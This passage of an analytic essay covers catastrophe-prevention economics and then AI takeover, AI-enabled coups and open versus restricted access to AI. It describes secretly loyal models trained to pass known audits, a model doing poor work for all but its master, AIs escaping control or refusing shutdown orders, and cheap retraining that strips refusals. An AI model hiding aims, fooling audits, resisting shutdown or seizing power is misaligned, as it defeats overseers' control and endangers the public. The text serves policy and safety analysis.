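All seven catastrophes pass the ordinary test, since willingness to pay to avert each one exceeds the cost. Averting all seven together also passes when η is 2, because it would take about 16% of consumption and society would pay up to 34%. Yet the best set to avert contains only five catastrophes when η is 2 and four when η is 4. Climate enters the set at the higher value because it is rare but severe, and a risk-averse society cares most about severe losses.

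In this model, averting all seven catastrophes is a mistake, but a far smaller one than averting none. With η at 2, averting the best five is worth the same as a permanent rise in consumption of about 28%, and averting all seven is worth about 27%. With η at 4, the figures are 51% and 48%.

It is also smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Martin and Pindyck had data from 196 countries for floods, storms and earthquakes, but for terrorism they relied on others' judgements. One estimate implied seven nuclear terrorist attacks a century and others implied one every two centuries, so Martin and Pindyck took a rough average. The cost of preventing a pandemic is their own best guess. They call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative. The exercise is better evidence that the best set of catastrophes to prevent is sensitive to assumptions than that any government should ignore earthquakes.

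### Partial and shared measures

Governments can rarely remove a danger completely. In the model, halving the rate at which a catastrophe strikes gives exactly half of B, but willingness to pay falls by less than half. If η is 2 and people would pay 50% to remove a danger, they would pay 33% to halve it.

The best plan then depends on how the cost rises as more of a danger is removed. If each further tenth of a given danger takes the same share of remaining consumption to remove, the planner should partly avert at most one catastrophe, apart from exact ties, and avert each of the others completely or not at all.

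If the first steps against each danger are almost free and the last are prohibitively expensive, the planner should instead do something about every danger, though less about each than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend. This is the closest the model comes to supporting preparation for every outcome, and it requires the same diminishing returns that favoured dividing a fixed budget.

Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that stops both nuclear and biological terrorism as a policy against one combined catastrophe. Its benefits add as before, but society pays only once. In the table, a separate measure against bioterrorism costs 3% of consumption and isn't worth buying when η is 4. With the same numbers, society should be willing to pay up to about 1.9% of consumption to extend the nuclear measure to biological attacks. The model could also include a measure that reduces one danger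 but increases another, by counting the increase as a negative benefit.

### Catastrophes that kill

The seven-catastrophe exercise converted pandemic deaths into lost consumption using a rough multiplier of five. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) model deaths directly. They consider an economic contraction that lowers everyone's consumption and a pandemic that kills a random share of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged.

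Martin and Pindyck measure the harm from deaths using the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay, or give up in wages, for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Most estimates fall between 3 and 10 times a person's lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With that value and η equal to 2, an event that kills 5% of the population does as much harm as one that cuts everybody's consumption by 26%.

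With η at 3, society would pay about 10% of its consumption to avert pandemics under Martin and Pindyck's lower-risk assumptions, in which a pandemic occurs on average once every 50 years and has a death rate of about 4%. Under their higher-risk assumptions, with pandemics twice as frequent and a greater threat from economic contractions, it would pay 18%. Without the background risk of contractions, the lower figure would be about 40% smaller.

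The rule that benefits add and costs multiply no longer holds, because deaths split the population into two groups whose losses have to be valued differently. A planner facing two dangers must work out welfare separately for averting neither, each one alone, or both. As before, once society has averted one danger, it is willing to pay a smaller share of its remaining resources to avert the other.

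The size of these figures depends on applying the value of a statistical life to the whole US population, which is questionable because economists infer that value from people's choices about small risks. The total comes to about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years. Martin and Pindyck accept that this overstates what society would pay. If they value a life at two or three times lifetime consumption, willingness to pay to avert pandemics falls to between 4% and 9%. They also note that a serious pandemic can damage the survivors' economy, as Covid-19 was doing while they wrote.

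### Why irreversible catastrophes interact the other way

No catastrophe in either of Martin and Pindyck's models kills everyone. Removing one danger leaves people richer and better able to bear the other, so removing the second becomes less valuable. This interaction reverses when either danger would kill everyone. Removing one then makes it more valuable to remove the other, because the chances of surviving each are multiplied together.

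The difference matters most when people can't prevent one of the dangers. That danger lowers the value of work on the others if it would end everything, but raises that value if it would only make people poorer and η is above 1.

A planner may also face one danger of each kind, such as human extinction and a deep recession. The irreversible pattern probably applies to that pair, because preventing extinction leaves more futures in which a recession could do harm, and preventing a recession makes the future somewhat better if humanity survives.

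### The scale of AI safety spending

Martin and Pindyck say that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning works well when projects are few and small relative to the economy. The cheapest of their seven projects, protection against earthquakes, costs 1% of consumption. For comparison, 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

Spending on AI safety is far below that. The *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, one of the larger funders, directed over $60 million in 2025. It puts another funder's giving at around $1 billion that year, but that figure isn't limited to AI safety. As a rough check, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in the field, 600 of them on technical research. Even at a generous $1 million each, to allow for computing and overheads, they would cost $1.1 billion a year, or about 0.0035% of US GDP. The earthquake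 project would cost almost 300 times as much, and safety spending would still be below 0.04% of GDP if it rose tenfold.

At that scale the higher threshold hardly matters. If society had already averted all seven catastrophes and η were 4, a new project would need a ratio of B to K above 5.4. Treating GDP and consumption as interchangeable, a safety programme costing 0.0035% of GDP would then have to be worth about 0.019% of consumption instead of 0.0035%. A programme with any real chance of preventing a catastrophe would be worth more than either figure.

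Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. At the value US policymakers place on a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), where he teaches, reports that the best level of spending is over 20% of GDP in some of his scenarios. A programme of that size would compete with protection against pandemics and climate change in the way Martin and Pindyck describe.

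A measure can also be expensive without a large budget. The working-paper version of Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP on the Covid-19 pandemic through reduced economic activity. A long halt to AI development could be costly in the same way if it meant giving up substantial economic growth, and anyone proposing one alongside other measures on that scale would need to assess them together. Two research grants for different AI dangers are far too small to interact in this way, so a funder can compare them without Martin and Pindyck's correction.

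## AI takeover and seizure of power by people using AI

Even cheap measures against one danger may make another more or less likely. AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups are an especially clear example, since both end in an illegitimate seizure of power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves, against the wishes of the people who built or run them. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses obedient AI systems to seize power.

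Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the coup in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). (Forethought is a research institute that works on AI strategy.) When Davidson announced the report online, he set out the two dangers as parallel chains of events:

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People develop superhuman AI | People develop superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI does not share its makers' aims and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
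| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

"Superhuman" means better than the top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. The report is about systems far more capable than any that existed when it came out.

### Three routes to a coup

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, Davidson drew on a book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that military plotters win by convincing every unit that the others have already joined, which is why they seize radio stations. In a mature democracy, soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution, so plotters rarely manage to convince them. After a coup, the plotters also need the rest of society to cooperate. One military government in Ghana met such widespread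 discontent that it handed power back. AI that could replace soldiers, officials and workers would weaken all these checks.

The most visible route to seizing power is through AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival country. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him, and the developers train them to follow both the law and his orders without settling which takes priority. He can then give an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the army could be enough if the rest did nothing while the situation was unclear.

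AI systems can also be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company might replace the engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until the company's systems controlled weapons. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But a plotter would face serious obstacles. Years later, somebody might find the loyalty by running a new test on an old copy of the model. An automated military would also use hundreds of different AI systems, and Davidson doubts a company could be sure of controlling them all.

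The remaining route is exclusive access to the best AI, and it doesn't require the army to use AI. A small group with far better systems than everyone else could hack military equipment, build its own drones in automated factories, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in elections and the courts. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and because executives may keep the most dangerous capabilities from their own staff, particularly once AI systems do the research.

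The routes also make one another easier. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could keep auditors with weaker tools from finding a model's secret loyalty. A secretly loyal model could do poor work for everyone except its master, giving that person exclusive access to its full abilities even if thousands of people used it.

In August 2025, Davidson told AXRP that he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and the chance of AI takeover at about the same. He called the coup figure "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a leader would have to attempt something egregious and the attempt would have to work, each with perhaps a 40% chance. That gives 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president might try.

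### Why solving one problem leaves the other

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. If it succeeds completely, an AI takeover becomes very unlikely. But making AI obedient doesn't determine whose orders it will obey. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, pointed out that a robot army loyal to a president is a product of alignment, since the robots do exactly what he wants.

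Davidson replied that failing to align AI doesn't prevent coups either, because a plotter only has to believe the AI is obedient. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the coup may succeed and the AI may later remove the new ruler. Only an AI that people know to be unreliable would deter the plotter.

Filan suggested another reason for hope. A company that managed to make a model secretly loyal to it should worry that the model is also hiding aims from the company, and an executive with a comfortable life might not accept even a 5% chance of starting an AI takeover. Davidson was not convinced, because a company ready to release the model anyway would already have accepted most of that risk. But he conceded that a plotter would have to push the AI into the military faster than rival companies, and that a company seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do so.

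AI takeover and seizure of power by people using AI fit more than one of the four relations between dangers. They have a common cause, the arrival of superhuman AI. An attempt by people to seize power can also lead to AI takeover, because the plotter has to trust AI systems with military power while most people, who could have helped supervise those systems, oppose the plot. A misaligned AI might also gain influence by offering power to ambitious people. But the two exclude each other as final outcomes, since only one party can end up in control.

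One way to address both AI takeover and seizure of power by people is to train AI systems to follow the law instead of a particular person. Forethought recommends this, along with rules that AI systems must refuse to help insert secret loyalties or bypass a company's security. But the law is often unclear, especially in the constitutional crises where it would matter most. Filan noted that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but never mentions an air force. He also worried that this approach could make states too stable, given that the United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson agreed that an automated military would have some built-in response to, say, California breaking away, whether or not anybody had chosen that response carefully.

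An AI that can refuse an illegal order can also wrongly refuse a legal one, including an order to stop, which would be dangerous if training had given it bad values. Forethought's proposal for autonomous weapons includes a remote off-switch that works without relying on the AI's judgement. This would help against both AI takeover and seizure of power by people, as long as a plotter couldn't use the switch to disable the loyal part of the army.

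### Measures that reduce both dangers

Davidson argues that most measures against coups also reduce the risk of AI takeover. The main shared measures work by similar means in the two cases:

| Measure | Effect on an AI-enabled coup | Effect on AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden aims | Find a loyalty that somebody trained into the model | Find aims that arose by accident in training |
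| Monitoring of AI activity | Shows who is using large amounts of computing power, and for what | Shows AI systems acting outside their instructions |
| Information security | Stops insiders from altering a model or using a copy without safeguards | Stops an AI from altering its successors or copying itself elsewhere |
| Transparency about capabilities | Warns others that a small group holds dangerous capabilities | Warns others that a model needs stronger controls |

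A company can adopt each of these measures and still protect itself against only one danger. Security against AI takeover is designed to stop the AI, but security against a coup must also work against the chief executive, who may have permission to see everything and the authority to demand more access. Similarly, a safety team that looks only for AI systems running without approval could miss a plotter's project that company leaders had approved.

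Audits are harder when somebody has hidden a loyalty on purpose. The people inserting it may know which tests the company uses and can train the model to pass them, whereas a model that became misaligned by accident would have to work out how to pass on its own. Davidson therefore expects undetectable secret loyalties to become possible before undetectable scheming by AI systems acting alone. Forethought recommends giving independent auditors access to a model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced it. It also proposes having different human teams control different stages of development, and having companies keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later tampering.

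Transparency has one possible drawback for preventing AI takeover. Someone who trusted a particular company to win the AI race and solve alignment might not want outsiders to see its progress and interfere. Davidson responds that no company deserves that much trust.

A planner can support these measures without deciding which outcome would be worse. They only need to judge whether the total reduction in risk justifies the drawbacks, which may include slower research and more people with access to company secrets.

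### Measures that pull in opposite directions

Davidson told AXRP that the main conflict is over whether to bring frontier AI development into a single project. A US congressional commission has called for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project.

A single AI project could reduce the risk of AI takeover by ending the race between companies, which pushes them to cut corners. It could also spend more on safety and make it harder for anyone, including the AI itself, to copy a model outside the project. But it would raise the risk of a coup, because no outside group would have AI good enough to audit the project's models, and no competitors would push it to share its best systems. If the whole government then relied on those systems, all of them could be secretly loyal to the same person or group.

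By contrast, two companies at a similar level could audit each other's models. One company's AI might control a military robot while the other's had the power to shut it down, so a plotter would need to corrupt both. However, the two companies may race each other, which centralisation was meant to prevent.

The design of AI projects matters as well as their number. Davidson thinks a central project designed to guard against coups might be safer than the situation in August 2025, when he saw few real checks on companies and little to stop a president from demanding AI without safeguards. He would still prefer several carefully regulated companies. Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless necessary to reduce other risks. If centralisation goes ahead, it recommends involving the courts, several legislative committees and ideally allied countries in oversight.

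Sharing access to powerful AI more widely has roughly the opposite effects. It makes a coup harder because opponents can use equally good AI to detect and resist the plot. But it may make AI takeover more likely if more people can run capable systems without proper supervision, or use them to develop stronger ones. More people would also look for faults in the models, which could reduce that risk, so the net effect on takeover depends on who gets access and to what.

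Forethought would decide access to each capability separately. It would share strategic advice widely, because a monopoly on it would be dangerous and broad use would probably do good. Hacking capabilities would go first to the people who defend critical systems, and the ability to carry out AI research would go to employees and auditors. Only a few people would have military capabilities, under the oversight of several government bodies. Denying everyone a capability is also risky, because anyone who got around the restriction would be the only person who had it. Giving the public the most powerful models is a much larger step than any of these and has its own dangers.

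### Which would be worse?

A planner choosing between conflicting measures needs to compare the harm from each outcome. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward the view that rule by a human dictator would be worse than rule by an AI, though most people who worry about AI takeover assume the opposite. The piece is a rough research note, released in January 2025 and updated that May.

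Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, and ordinary life still does. AI developers can reward kindness and honesty instead, and can watch a model far more closely than society watches a person. Davidson found the models of the time more patient, honest and selfless than people.

A comparison of AI takeover with human seizure of power should consider only the AIs and people who would actually seize it. An AI takeover would show that the AI's training had gone badly wrong. Davidson argues that the main failure would be in teaching the AI to accept human control. An AI could have broadly good values and still refuse that control. A person who seizes a country is likely to be unusually narcissistic and might be vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI with strange aims would have no reason to be cruel. Davidson also expects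 an AI capable of taking over to avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make, although a ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. People know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values could be so strange that it would create nothing people care about. Companies increasingly train AI in automated environments that reward finishing a task, using resources well and meeting deadlines. An AI shaped mainly by those rewards might fill the future with activity of no value to anyone. A dictator who already had complete security and enormous wealth would have less reason to mistreat people than one still fighting for power.

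Readers of the first version challenged the argument. One found the considerations reasonable but concluded from them, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would be better on average. Another thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because an AI would then be more likely to seize power and have worse values. A third objected that AI systems trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted. There was also disagreement over whether human overseers could detect selfishness in an AI much more capable than themselves.

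One reply to comparisons between AI takeover and people seizing power with AI is that alignment work mostly matters in futures where it narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails. An AI that is narrowly misaligned may keep some human values, so the takeovers that alignment work could prevent could be less bad than the average AI takeover.

It is reasonable to think a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, about as bad, or worse, because the evidence about both is limited. The good behaviour of chatbots in early 2025 is weak evidence of how a later system would behave after escaping control, and past dictators are an imperfect guide to one who no longer needs human supporters.

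The comparison is also harder because Davidson's note is about someone taking over the whole world, whereas a coup might affect only one country. Forethought warns that after a coup in the leading AI country, the new rulers might come to dominate other countries and use AI to stay in power indefinitely. If half of such coups led to permanent control of the world and did as much harm as an AI takeover, and the other half did a tenth as much, the average harm would be 55% of an AI takeover's.

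### Working with the harm ratio

The disagreement matters only for some decisions. Let r be the harm from a coup divided by the harm from an AI takeover. If a measure cuts the probability of a coup by c percentage points but raises the probability of an AI takeover by t points, it reduces expected harm when

r × c > t, or equivalently r > t/c.

Suppose a measure cuts coup risk by 2 percentage points and raises AI takeover risk by 0.5 points. The measure is worthwhile only if a coup is more than a quarter as bad as an AI takeover. If the two are equally bad, the measure does as much good as cutting takeover risk by 1.5 points. If a coup is a tenth as bad, the measure does as much harm as raising takeover risk by 0.3 points.

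A central project might instead raise coup risk by 2 percentage points and cut takeover risk by 0.5. It would then be worthwhile only if a coup were less than a quarter as bad as an AI takeover. Two advisers could therefore agree on the project's effects but disagree about whether to build it, because they disagree about how bad a coup would be compared with a takeover. If the project cut takeover risk by 3 points, that disagreement would matter only if one of them thought a coup was more than one and a half times as bad.

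Finnveden made the same point in an online discussion of the report. He warned that anybody who thinks a coup is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover has to be careful about how each anti-coup measure affects the risk of takeover. He said these effects vary a lot. If governments demanded more alignment audits because they feared coups, that would help against both dangers, but other measures might make AI takeover more likely.

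He was answering a reader who had gone further, arguing that a successful coup might end the race that creates most of the takeover risk. If a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, a coup would then be an improvement whenever the chance of takeover was otherwise above 10%. With a 30% chance of takeover, the expected loss would be 30% without a coup and 10% with one.

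Finnveden agreed that less risk of AI takeover would remain after a coup, but disputed the comparison. If AI systems seized a country and handed it to the plotter as instructed, alignment would probably have gone well in that future even without the coup. The chance of AI takeover there might have been only 3%, in which case preventing the coup would reduce the expected loss from 10% to 3%.

Another participant doubted that a coup would lower the takeover risk by much. The race between countries could continue, and a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler as a useful front while it gathered more power. A world that had failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected basic alignment work. Even if a coup were only a tenth as bad as a takeover, one that reduced the chance of takeover from 30% to 20% would barely lower the expected loss. The loss would be 20% from takeover plus a tenth of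 the remaining 80%, or 28% in total, compared with 30% without a coup.

These figures are invented, but they show why a planner has to estimate r and also ask what would have happened in the particular futures where the measure prevents a coup.

### How neglected is power concentration?

Davidson told AXRP that he ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance, after AI takeover, but thought extra effort on coups would do more good because so few people worked on them. He ranked coups above terrorism using AI because many people want more power and very few want everyone to die.

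*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also places the wider problem of power concentration through AI among the most pressing in the world. The organisation counts only a few dozen people working on it, at a handful of organisations, and fewer still doing so full-time. By comparison, technical AI safety had about 600 full-time researchers in 2025.

A difference in how many people work on each danger could outweigh a large difference in severity. Suppose the two dangers are equally likely, 600 people work on preventing AI takeover and 30 on preventing coups, and the benefit of adding one person is inversely proportional to the number already there. A newcomer would then reduce the probability of a coup by 20 times as much as that of an AI takeover. Preventing coups would be the better choice if a coup were more than a twentieth as bad as an AI takeover,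 so even someone who thinks it is only a tenth as bad should choose it.

The shared measures weaken this argument, because many people who work on AI takeover are also reducing the risk of a coup. If 200 of the 600 were developing audits, security and monitoring that protected equally well against coups, 230 people would in effect be working on coups. The newcomer's advantage would fall from 20 times to about 2.6, and a coup would have to be more than 38% as bad as an AI takeover for the newcomer to do more good by working on coups. The case for extra effort is therefore strongest for work that research on AI takeover leaves out, such as security measures that constrain chief executives and rules about who may command military AI.

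80,000 Hours warns that some of that work could backfire if done badly. One reader of the coup report worried that leaders would use the danger to justify putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Although 80,000 Hours ranks the problem so highly, it advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly, unless they are well placed to help.

Hadshar, who wrote the profile, cautions in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that it doesn't represent a consensus. Among people who mainly fear a deliberate seizure of power, some worry about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Other people expect power to concentrate without anyone planning it. For example, if governments got most of their revenue from AI companies instead of from taxes on workers, they would have less reason to keep citizens prosperous.

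In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that such gradual changes could leave a small elite in control of the most important political and economic decisions. An audit for secret loyalties would find nothing wrong if every AI system were doing its job lawfully. Hadshar was more hopeful about giving several branches of government access to the best AI, so that a legislature or court could keep up with the executive it is supposed to check.

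## Widely available AI and tightly held AI

Restricting access to the most capable AI models reduces one risk but increases another, as Barak noted. It keeps the models from people who would use them to cause mass harm, but it gives a few companies or governments great power over everyone else, with an AI-enabled coup as the extreme case.

In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025) calls wide access to AI "Let It Rip" and restriction "Lock It Down". "Let It Rip" means deregulating AI and publishing models openly, so that every business, laboratory and 16-year-old can use the latest ones. Harris expects this to end in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, easier attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous new uses of biology. "Lock It Down" means heavy regulation that leaves AI to a few trusted organisations. He expects this to end in dystopia,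 with wealth and power held by a few and authoritarian states constantly watching their citizens. He says people who favour one direction don't want to talk about where it leads.

Harris wants a "narrow path" on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level. This principle doesn't tell a government which models to restrict, but some of his first steps are more specific. He would limit chaos by keeping manipulative AI companions away from children and introducing product liability for AI. He would also guard against dystopia by campaigning against pervasive surveillance and protecting whistleblowers in AI companies. A government could do all of this without deciding how open AI should be, since a developer can be liable for a model whether or not the model is public. But these steps are small compared with the dangers. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but it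 doesn't stop a terrorist who already has the model.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the same conflict for technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, but it cannot undo an invention once it is made.

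A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but somebody would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and nobody could have removed all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion) would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment.

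Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing mass harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

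If such a technology spread, states would need to catch almost everyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines a system in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software interprets the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He accepts that the same system could protect a despotic regime from rebellion.

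Waiting for a clear danger before building the system might not work, because construction would take years and there might be only days of warning. Building it early and leaving it mostly switched off creates what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". But he also suggests that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic, and he does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

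Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he warns against designing policy around unlikely, extreme cases. Past data would only partly address Bostrom's argument, which is about an invention unlike earlier ones. But the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely such an invention is.

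The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that superintelligent AI would make black balls (technologies that could devastate civilisation) easier to find and use. Companies can train their own models to refuse dangerous requests, but he doubts this safeguard will last as models spread. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen still doesn't want AI companies to become more powerful. He thinks extra effort nearly always does more good building governance and defences elsewhere in society.

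### Is the middle safest?

When widely available AI and tightly held AI are both dangerous, a compromise seems natural. Let r be the degree of restriction, from 0, where anyone can have any model, to 1, where one organisation controls them all. Suppose misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when r is 0 and no chance when r is 1, while concentrated power has no chance of causing one when r is 0 and a 10% chance when r is 1.

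If the dangers are 10%(1 − r)² and 10%r², each is 2.5% at the halfway point and the total is 5%. If they are 10%√(1 − r) and 10%√r, each is about 7.1% at the halfway point and the total is about 14%. If they are 10%(1 − r) and 10%r, the total is 10% at every value of r.

| Restriction (r) | Total danger, squares | Total danger, straight lines | Total danger, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
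| 0.1 | 8.2% | 10% | 12.6% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 14.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.2% | 10% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With the squares, raising r from 0 to 0.1 lowers the danger from misuse by 1.9 percentage points and raises the danger from concentrated power by only 0.1 points. This might happen if a few capabilities, such as help with designing pathogens, caused most of the misuse danger, and withholding them gave nobody much power. With the square roots, the same step lowers the danger from misuse by only 0.5 points and raises the danger from concentrated power by 3.2. This might happen if one leaked copy could arm everyone, while even a modest licensing system let a government decide which companies survived.

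The two curves could also differ in shape. If misuse follows the square root and concentrated power follows the square, the lowest total is 9.3%, when r is about 0.3. The compromise is then barely better than either extreme, and raising r to 0.9 would increase the total to 11.3%.

The best r also depends on how severe each catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe from concentrated power did twice as much harm as one from misuse, the best r with the squares would fall from one half to one third. With the square roots, the planner should share the models completely.

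Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk from them by only 5% or 10%, which is a reason to expect an unfavourable curve for the worst kinds of misuse. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to succeed, so he spreads his probability evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

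Keeping a model from half of the people who would use it to end civilisation should reduce the risk about as little as halving their number. Over a range of six orders of magnitude, keeping it from 90% of them would cut the risk by 17%, and keeping it from 99.9% would halve it. Restriction would therefore achieve little until it was almost complete. Partial restriction could still be sensible for tools that help with fraud, because each criminal does separate damage and keeping a tool from half of them roughly halves the harm.

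### Limiting the spread

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that threats of retaliation can't deter terrorists who are willing to die, so a world that lets everybody have powerful AI must be able to block every weapon AI makes available. They doubt that it could, because some weapons, including biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Wide access would also let more groups develop advanced AI, which would make it harder to pause development if the systems proved uncontrollable.

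Barnett and Scher rate four scenarios on the dangers they most want to avoid. "Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: countries jointly stop dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project: the US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
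| Light touch: companies develop AI with little intervention | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage: rival states deter one another from advancing | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Moving from a light touch to a national project lowers the danger of misuse from high to low but raises the danger of lock-in from mid to high. This is the conflict Harris describes. Moving to a halt instead lowers the danger of misuse just as much without raising the danger of lock-in. In these ratings, a halt does at least as well as every other scenario on all four dangers, so a planner who accepted the ratings wouldn't need to decide which danger was more likely or worse.

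One explanation is that a halt stops governments and companies from building the most dangerous systems, so nobody has exclusive control of them. But the ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they describe a halt that countries have managed to put in place. Barnett and Scher list how hard a halt is to implement as a drawback. If an attempted halt failed because one country continued in secret, that country could end up with the monopoly that a planner fears.

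For now they ask governments only to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous projects worldwide if governments later decide to. They concede that someone could abuse it for authoritarian ends and suggest multilateral enforcement to reduce that risk. They also doubt that wide access to AI spreads power as much as its supporters hope. They expect great economic inequality even with several AI developers, and they think a person trying to seize power could still use methods such as extortion.

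### The case for resilience

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which limits who can have a dangerous technology. They reject the idea that policymakers can settle the matter by compromise. Nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates the market in fewer companies. Encouraging open models spreads power but might release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they think people misusing AI, or using it to gain power, is a more realistic danger than a runaway system.

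Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails might ask it to collect public information about an employee and then write a persuasive message, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives, in email filters, browsers and staff training. These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI.

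*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, argues that the spread of AI would be harder to prevent than the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, even though enriched uranium is scarce. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and the main techniques for building it are well known. A government determined to prevent its spread might have to license models, restrict open releases and control what researchers publish. A breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could then make all these controls ineffective.

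Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is in computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download many of them. Defenders gained a great deal from these tools because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful, when teenagers could bring down major websites. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, which are poorly defended now. They concede that the US government is bad at the coordinated work this requires, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

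The precedent is weaker for biology, because nobody can repair a human body as quickly as software. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These controls work only as long as an attack requires something scarce or conspicuous, so they wouldn't stop Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made of glass and metal.

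AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, among other claims. But that dispute doesn't settle whether resilience can prevent misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, attackers don't have to wait for businesses to adopt a technology. The answer depends on whether a particular capability helps attackers more than defenders.

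The two sides agree more about specific measures than about principles. Bostrom describes universal surveillance but suggests starting with partial steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. That would restrict a dangerous tool without restricting AI models, and it fits well with Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to screen DNA orders.

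### Staged access to GPT-6 Astra

Forethought proposes deciding access to each capability separately, an approach that doesn't fit on a single scale from open to closed. OpenAI did something similar in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

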